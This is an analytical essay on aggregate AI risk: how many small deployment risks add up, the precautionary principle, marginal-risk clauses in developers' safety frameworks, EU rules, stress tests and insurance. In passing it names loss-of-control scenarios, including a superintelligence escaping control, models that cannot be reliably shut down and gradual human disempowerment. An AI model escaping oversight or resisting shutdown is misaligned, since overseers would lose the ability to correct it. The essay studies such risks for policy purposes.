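Even if AI's harms interact strongly and nobody resists in time, a disaster is not yet an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on this difference. They describe a typical path in which an AI-related hazard has real effects, the effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and recovery fails. Each step needs its own evidence, and good evidence for the early steps does not carry over to the later ones. They also separate three permanent outcomes, each of which requires something more than severe disruption:

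| Permanent outcome | What would also have to happen | What works against it |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | The harm reaches every surviving group | People are spread across the world and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees |
| Irreversible collapse | Survivors lose every means of rebuilding | They may keep enough knowledge and resources, and need not recreate today's institutions |
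| Permanent disempowerment | People lose their influence and every realistic way to regain it | They may still be able to replace AI systems, change the rules or manage without AI |

Two of Bales's routes, concentration of power and systemic control loss, lead mainly to disempowerment, so the facts that make extinction difficult, such as people living on remote islands, offer little reassurance about them. Disempowerment can also happen without a sudden disaster. Whether it counts as an existential catastrophe depends partly on values. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that handing control to trustworthy AI could be very good, given how selfish and incompetent people can be.

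Even a small chance of falling each year would make a worldwide dictatorship unlikely to be permanent. If the yearly chance were 1%, the dictatorship would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. If it were 0.1%, the chance of lasting that long would be 37%. Anyone arguing that AI could make a dictatorship permanent therefore has to explain how it would almost eliminate the usual causes of a regime's fall, such as disputed successions, mutinies, economic failure and foreign rivals. Automated soldiers, for example, might prevent mutinies but would not settle who inherits command of them.

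A long wait for recovery does not prove that the damage is permanent either. A country that still lacks reliable electricity 20 years after a collapse may get it back in the 21st year. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for evidence about why recovery would remain impossible, as well as evidence that it has not happened yet.

They divide the total risk into two parts:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + P(permanent loss without that catastrophe)

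Here *Q* is the chance that humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes after a civilisation-scale catastrophe. To take invented numbers, suppose that such a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, that *Q* is 99%, and that gradual disempowerment without a catastrophe has a 0.5% chance of becoming permanent. The total risk of permanent loss is then 0.6%. Halving the chance of catastrophe would save a great many lives but would lower that total only to 0.55%. If *Q* were 80%, the total would be 2.5%, and preventing catastrophes would reduce it much more. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree about what to do first.

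Nobody can measure *Q* directly, but researchers can measure smaller quantities, such as how often people detect dangerous AI behaviour in time, how often they then stop it, and how quickly essential services recover. The incidents of 2026 provide a little of this evidence, but the three-day repair of one agency's network is almost useless for predicting recovery after a disaster that leaves no working country to send help.

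The most useful evidence about disempowerment would show whether people can take decisions back from AI. A hospital may have the legal right to switch off its scheduling AI but no staff who remember how to plan the shifts. Sienicki and Sienicki call for fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for switching over. Regular tests would show whether control was becoming harder to recover long before anyone could call the loss permanent.

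### What "plausible enough" establishes

Bales compares his approach to the way NASA studies how a space mission could fail, where a failure only has to be plausible enough to be worth investigating. He does not claim to have shown that a polycrisis catastrophe is more likely than not, or that anyone should act to reduce the risk.

His argument meets that modest standard. But three claims that are each plausible can still be implausible together. Suppose HARMS has a 90% chance of being true, INTERACTION has a 50% chance if HARMS is true, and CATASTROPHE has a 2% chance if both are. The chance that all three are true is 0.9%, which would easily justify a research programme. If the chance of CATASTROPHE is instead one in ten million, the combined chance is about 1 in 22 million. The result depends almost entirely on CATASTROPHE, which has the least evidence and can't be tested the way NASA's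 engineers can test a valve. Calling it "plausible enough" does not distinguish between these two cases.

The standard also gives no way to choose between threats. Many disasters are plausible enough to investigate, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the quality of the evidence, competing risks and what is lost by neglecting other work all matter. Bales's argument can therefore support fairly cheap research more easily than an expensive policy meant only to prevent a polycrisis.

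His two tentative suggestions avoid much of this difficulty. He would put particular effort into limiting the concentration of power and protecting society's capacity to reflect and cooperate. Both would help against ordinary corruption, fraud and bad government, so the case for them does not depend on the probability of an existential catastrophe.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that could help make the later steps less speculative, such as workers' share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. No single measure would be enough. For example, a fall in workers' share would fit gradual disempowerment and the rise of a small human elite equally well. To tell them apart, researchers would also need to know whether the owners of AI companies can still overrule their own systems, and how often they do.

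## Why each decision can look safe when the total is not

Arguments about catastrophe concern the total risk, but people usually approve AI one use at a time. Suppose a government lets an organisation deploy an AI system only if the system has less than a 1% chance of causing a national disaster. A hundred organisations apply, each shows that its system has a 0.1% chance, and all are approved. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 9.5%.

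The result depends on whether the rule is applied to a single deployment or to all hundred, even if every applicant was honest and the systems never affect each other. Interaction between the systems could raise the total risk, while a shared cause of failure could lower it to as little as 0.1% if all the systems failed only in the same rare case.

A stricter limit helps only if the government knows how many systems to expect. A limit of 0.01% per system would hold the total risk from a hundred systems to about 1%, but a thousand systems that each just met the limit would bring the total back to 9.5%. An applicant could also get around any per-system limit by splitting one large project into ten small ones.

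The government could instead set a risk budget of 1% for all the systems combined and stop approving them when the budget is used up. It would then refuse the eleventh applicant, whose system is exactly as safe as the first ten. That may seem unfair, and it rewards whoever applies early. A better budget would favour the most useful systems, so that a shopping assistant did not take the place of a program for cancer scans. Officials would then have to compare benefits as well as risks.

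### Precaution over time

The precautionary principle might seem to solve the problem, because it was designed for dangers that people do not yet understand well. Stefansson, in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, cites a well-known version from the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The principle is also part of European Union environmental law. Vredenburgh uses a rough version, under which decision-makers should avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm.

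The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues in *Time for caution* (2022) that precautionary principles struggle with risks that build up over time. Such a principle applies only once the likelihood and severity of a harm pass some threshold. But the risks that pass it typically result from many smaller ones that each fall below it. The principle can therefore prevent a large risk only if it constrains a whole series of decisions, and its usual wording includes no guidance on how to do this.

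Thoma adds that even a principle that covers a series of decisions invites delay. First, thresholds are vague. If the limit could be either 1% or 1.2%, nobody can say which deployment crosses it, so there is always a case for allowing one more. Second, people tend to ignore risks they have already survived. Ten deployments at 0.1% each carry a combined risk just under a 1% limit. If nothing goes wrong, officials may feel entitled to start counting again from zero. Each batch of ten then stays within the limit, but after ten batches the country has run a total risk of 9.5%.

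Most AI systems stay in use, so officials should keep their risk in the total when they consider the next one. A model that controls part of a power grid, for example, can still fail next year. Starting again from zero is reasonable after a one-day trial that ends safely, because its risk is over and it doesn't make the next trial more dangerous.

Looking only at future risk has a different weakness. Whether the trials stay within the limit depends on how far ahead the company chooses to publish its plans. Before the first of a hundred planned one-day trials, the risk ahead is 9.5%, well over the limit. If the company announces only ten trials at a time, the risk from announced trials still ahead never exceeds 1%.

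Vredenburgh applies Thoma's argument to AI. Someone who considers one AI system at a time will see a small risk and a large benefit, such as better medical care or public services. She thinks the precautionary principle would probably require deploying it, though the principle as she states it would only permit this, and the benefits would supply the reason to go ahead. Someone who considers all the decisions together will see a large risk, and the principle will probably recommend caution.

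Vredenburgh argues that no policy here is acceptable under both scopes, because they lead to opposite recommendations. The principle doesn't determine which scope is right, so how far ahead politicians look will depend on culture and habit. She is pessimistic because of their short-sighted response to climate change. The problem also applies to sudden catastrophes, since each slightly more advanced model may add only a little to the chance that a superintelligence escapes control.

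### Would an ideal rule do better?

Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a description of politics and add another problem. If Europe banned AI development as a precaution, the total harm would hardly change, because the United States and China would continue. But they argue that an ideal version of the principle would still require a ban at some point, for two reasons.

One approach, called sophisticated choice, is to take into account how a decision now will affect later decisions. Each year of development builds AI deeper into society and makes further development more likely, so a fair assessment of this year's AI should include some of the risk from later years.

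A deployment can add more risk by making others more likely than it adds directly. Suppose the first deployment has a 0.1% chance of directly causing a disaster and raises the chance that a hundred others follow by 20 percentage points. If those others have a combined risk of 9.5%, the first deployment's full contribution to the risk is about 2%, so it fails the 1% test that it passed on its direct risk alone. If it raises the chance of the others following by only 5 points, its contribution is about 0.6%, and it still passes.

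The argument works best for a decision-maker who strongly influences what happens next. Cappelen and colleagues write as if humanity made one decision each year. A single hospital or company can reply, often truthfully, that the other 99 deployments will happen whatever it does, in which case its full contribution is only 0.1%. Sophisticated choice therefore gives governments and leading AI companies a much stronger reason for restraint than it gives the many organisations that only use AI.

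Their other reason is that the risk grows every year and must eventually pass whatever level the principle allows, which triggers a ban. They concede that it may be hard in practice to tell when this has happened. But the argument also depends on somebody adding up the risk. Someone who looks at one year at a time will eventually see the limit crossed if each year's AI is more dangerous than the last. But if each year adds the same 0.1%, only a running total will ever reach a limit of 1%. Keeping a running total means choosing the wider scope, and Vredenburgh says the principle leaves that choice open.

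So the reply shows that an ideal decision-maker who kept a running total would stop, but not that the precautionary principle requires anyone to keep one. A separate argument for the wider scope is that a disaster does just as much harm whether one large risk or a hundred small ones led to it. That argument seems convincing, and it doesn't depend on the precautionary principle.

Vagueness is easier to deal with. Driving doesn't become dangerous at exactly 50 kilometres an hour, but a precise speed limit still works better than telling people to drive at a reasonable speed. Stefansson points out that precautionary rules must either set a threshold or treat some differences in catastrophic risk as too small to matter. A rule that ignores every difference of 0.1% will do so even when there are a hundred of them, so an arbitrary limit on the total is better.

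*Regulatory Intervention* (Nelson, 2025) describes environmental laws that aim to keep the combined effect of many activities below a threshold of acceptable harm. Lawmakers can try to reduce each activity's impact, offset it elsewhere, restore what people have damaged or help people cope. They can use orders, incentives or persuasion, or the state can do the work itself. For AI, an offset might require a company that releases a model good at hacking to pay for repairs to other people's software. But the total is harder to measure for AI risk than for river pollution, where an inspector can measure everyone's pollution at once by taking a sample downstream of the last factory. AI risk can't be sampled this way, so a running total would consist of estimates.

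If careful reflection fails, societies may act only after an accident. Vredenburgh calls this strategy "deploy and hope for accidents" and objects that a regulator who deliberately keeps safety rules loose, so that an accident will build support for a ban, is using the victims as a mere means to help others. If the regulator doesn't intend this, survival depends on luck, because the accident would have to be bad enough to prompt a ban without being an existential catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues, replying to other critics, say they support making use of accidents that happen, but not causing them. That position avoids the moral objection, but survival would still depend on luck.

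### Comparing each model with its rivals

AI companies face the same problem when they compare a new model with what is already available. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to some baseline. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the AI policy research group GovAI, that baseline might be a world with no AI models, or one with only the models of 2023. But the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon indicate that they also consider risk relative to their competitors' models. If a rival releases a similar model with weaker safeguards, these companies may weaken their own.

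Suppose a rule lets each new model add up to 10% to the existing risk, and every release adds the full 10%. The first release raises the risk from 1 to 1.1. The next company compares its model with this new level, so its release raises the risk to 1.21. After ten releases the risk is 1.1<sup>10</sup>, or about 2.6 times the original level, even though every company followed the rule. At this rate, three companies that each released four models a year would roughly triple the risk in a year.

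A fixed baseline would prevent this. If nobody may raise the risk more than 10% above its 2023 level, a first release that raises it by 10% leaves no room for later ones. But such a rule may also keep a model off the market when criminals can already download an equally dangerous one, which would hurt honest users a lot and hardly slow the criminals. This is the strongest argument for taking rivals' releases into account. Anthropic argued similarly in its October 2024 policy that its own addition to the risk would be small in such a situation. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. Google DeepMind made a related point in its February 2025 framework, that its precautions might protect society only if other developers took similar ones. Both companies have since revised their policies.

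The reasoning is much stronger for misuse than for accidents. A criminal who can already use one company's unguarded model gains little from a second. But a rival's recklessness doesn't make a company's own model less likely to escape control. If each of five companies has a model with an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 4.9%, and the fifth model adds almost as much risk as the first.

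Even for misuse, companies that assess only marginal risk can all leave out the same danger. Suppose two companies are about to release equally good hacking models. Either model alone would raise the chance of a major attack from 1% to 5%, and releasing both would raise it no further. Each company expects the other to go ahead, so it concludes that its own release adds no risk. Both release, and the chance of an attack rises by four percentage points, but neither company's assessment includes any of that increase.

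OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which introduced the version of April 2025, partly guards against this. The company writes that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. An expected release is therefore not enough. OpenAI also promises to do four things:

- confirm rigorously that the risk has really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
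- check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's

These conditions are stricter than a bare comparison, but they still leave room for a gradual decline. If a rival's safeguards stop half of misuse attempts, OpenAI could weaken its own from stopping 99% to stopping 60% and still be more protective. The least careful company would then influence everyone's standards. The condition about overall risk should prevent a large drop. But "meaningfully" is as vague as Thoma's thresholds, and ten increases that are each too small to be meaningful can add up to a meaningful one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves the final decision on safeguards to the company's leaders, with oversight from a board committee, so OpenAI would largely judge its own effect on total risk.

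OpenAI may soon change these rules. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical level of hacking ability. On 1 September the company still applied the existing framework. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the critical level, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards. But as more such models appear, each new one will seem to add less risk, so the rewritten clause on rivals will matter more than the old one did.

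Companies could reduce the problem by publishing how much risk each model adds compared with rivals' current models, and how much it adds compared with the models available in a fixed earlier year. The difference would show how much risk the whole industry had added since that year.

### Who adds up the risk

A company can check its own models thoroughly without knowing the total risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes checks at every stage, with isolated test environments during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release. OpenAI can't learn from these measures how many power companies rely on the same model, or what a rival will release next month.

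The Federation of American Scientists also concluded, from workshops and other contributions involving more than 300 people, that AI risk "does not sit within any single domain or threat actor". It wants governments to build the expertise to assess AI across domains without relying entirely on companies' assurances. To do this, governments would need access to information that companies prefer to keep secret. They would also have to avoid counting the same harm twice when a cyber agency and a bank regulator both report it.

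The European Union has gone furthest towards writing total risk into law. Its AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products and services that use the models. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model is capable enough to fall under this definition if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet their duties.

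OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which gives an idea of what developers assess under the code, covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control includes being unable to shut a model down reliably, and autonomous conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Manipulation means strategically distorting people's behaviour, as in a campaign to influence an election. A user's gradual loss of trust in other people while talking to a friendly chatbot would probably not count as manipulation.

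These rules measure how dangerous one large model could be, so "systemic" has a narrower meaning in the Act than in banking. A hundred models below the threshold could together do more harm than one large model, but no developer would have to assess their combined effect. Developers do send their reports to the European Commission's AI Office, which could make much better use of them by comparing them for shared weaknesses than by judging each one alone.

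Developers must spend staff time on testing and paperwork to meet the rules, which may also delay some models. Part of the burden comes from having several sets of rules. According to OpenAI's announcement, its *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how the company's practices fit both the European code and a Californian law, while the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. A small developer would find three sets of obligations harder to manage than OpenAI does.

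### Stress tests

Central banks run stress tests to check whether each bank would have enough capital and cash to get through a shock such as a crash in house prices. These tests do not require anyone to divide the risk between actors. Vredenburgh recommends testing the resilience of whole systems in a similar way, and says that methods for measuring society's vulnerability to AI still need a lot of work.

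Testing organisations separately can have the same problem of scope. Suppose ten hospitals use AI to plan their shifts, and each plans to hire 50 temporary planners from the same agency if the AI fails. The agency has 200 planners, so each hospital passes when tested alone. If the AI fails at all ten on the same day, they need 500 planners, and the agency has enough for only four hospitals. A useful test would simulate the failure at all ten at once and check whether their plans rely on the same help.

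The main strength of a stress test is that it needs no estimate of how likely the shock is. A single test also covers risks from several kinds of actor, because it doesn't matter whether the shock comes from a hacker, a faulty update or a government order. But a government can't learn from the test whether the shock is likely enough to be worth preparing for. The test also covers only shocks that somebody thought of, and it would miss damage that builds up slowly unless officials repeated it and compared the results over the years.

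Running a test on paper is fairly cheap. Switching off the AI for an afternoon gives better evidence but disrupts work. The largest cost comes afterwards, when an organisation that fails the test has to keep more staff, cash or equipment in reserve. Everyone could also pass by buying the same backup. The ten hospitals would then depend on one backup company instead of one AI supplier, and the next test would have to include the backup company's failure too.

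### What insurers count

Insurers have a financial reason to add up risks. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. It will pay $10 million a year on average. If the failures are independent, its payouts will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If all the firms rent one model and fail only when the model does, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays $1 billion about once every 100 years and nothing in the other years.

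Each firm looks the same in both cases, so an insurer that studied its customers one by one could not tell which case it faced. It would have to ask which model each one uses. An insurer that can't find out may decide not to cover AI at all. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, describes such a retreat and proposes four changes in American policy to build an insurance market that speeds up the use of AI. His main concern is adoption, but the retreat also matters for safety. When insurers exclude AI, the losses stay with the firms and their customers, and insurers lose their reason to look for connections between the firms.

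Warnings about the total risk are getting stronger. In August, Insurance Business' *The Fed just doubled its AI risk warning* (2026) described frontier AI as the most immediate threat to the global financial system. But to set a price, an insurer needs an estimate of how much it would have to pay, and firms have made too few large claims to provide one.

One way around this is to estimate the cost of events that have not happened. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and argues that it should require the same for the most severe AI risks. If every insurer had to estimate its losses from the same event, such as a week without one large AI supplier, the government could add up the estimates. Comparing the totals for different events would show which shared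 dependencies matter most, even if nobody agreed on how likely each event was.

Such an exercise would mainly require insurers' time and would produce estimates of how much they might have to pay. Those estimates would leave out much of the possible harm. If an insurer's policies cover its customers for at most $1 billion in total, it would pay the same for a disaster that costs them $50 billion as for one that costs them $2 billion. People can't insure themselves against the loss of democracy, and after an existential catastrophe there would be nobody to pay. Insurance is therefore most informative about frequent, moderate losses and least informative about the losses that worry Bales and Kasirzadeh.

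### Resilience in infrastructure

The Carnegie study of December 2026 examines the organisations that depend on AI rather than the models. Pendleton and colleagues compare a bank, where a failing model might send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, with a water company, where a failing control system might cut off the water supply. A model can be safe enough for the bank but not for the water company, so an assessment of the model alone, like those under the European code, can't show whether a particular use is safe.

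They also point out that AI in turn depends on electricity, water and communications infrastructure. This mutual dependence can make two networks collapse together. They expect AI to gradually replace workers, which would leave fewer people able to step in during a failure. In January 2024 they warned about relying on a few huge cloud companies, and they say several large outages have since shown the danger.

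They propose starting now to make AI in infrastructure more resilient, using practices already established for other technology. The advice is for federal and state governments, companies and other organisations in the United States, though they think it is relevant elsewhere. Because the work is spread so widely, each power company could make its own AI more resilient without anyone noticing that they all rely on the same data centre, unless some agency collected the details. The approach also does little about harms that don't pass through infrastructure, such as manipulation or a deliberately released disease.

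Pendleton and colleagues argue that investment in AI is now large enough to pay for resilience, and that correcting mistakes later could be prohibitively expensive. Suppose manual controls cost $2 million to build into a new power station control system, but $20 million to add afterwards. Building them in is worthwhile if the company has more than a one-in-ten chance of having to add them later, even without counting any blackouts they prevent. These numbers are invented, and the real ratio will vary between systems.

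The Federation of American Scientists suggests asking whether the evidence will arrive before the choice becomes hard to reverse, which helps to decide when such spending is justified. A city can wait a year for better evidence about a chatbot that answers parking questions, because it can switch the chatbot off in an afternoon. It should ask for much more evidence in advance from a water company that plans to let AI run the pumps and to dismiss the staff who can run them by hand.
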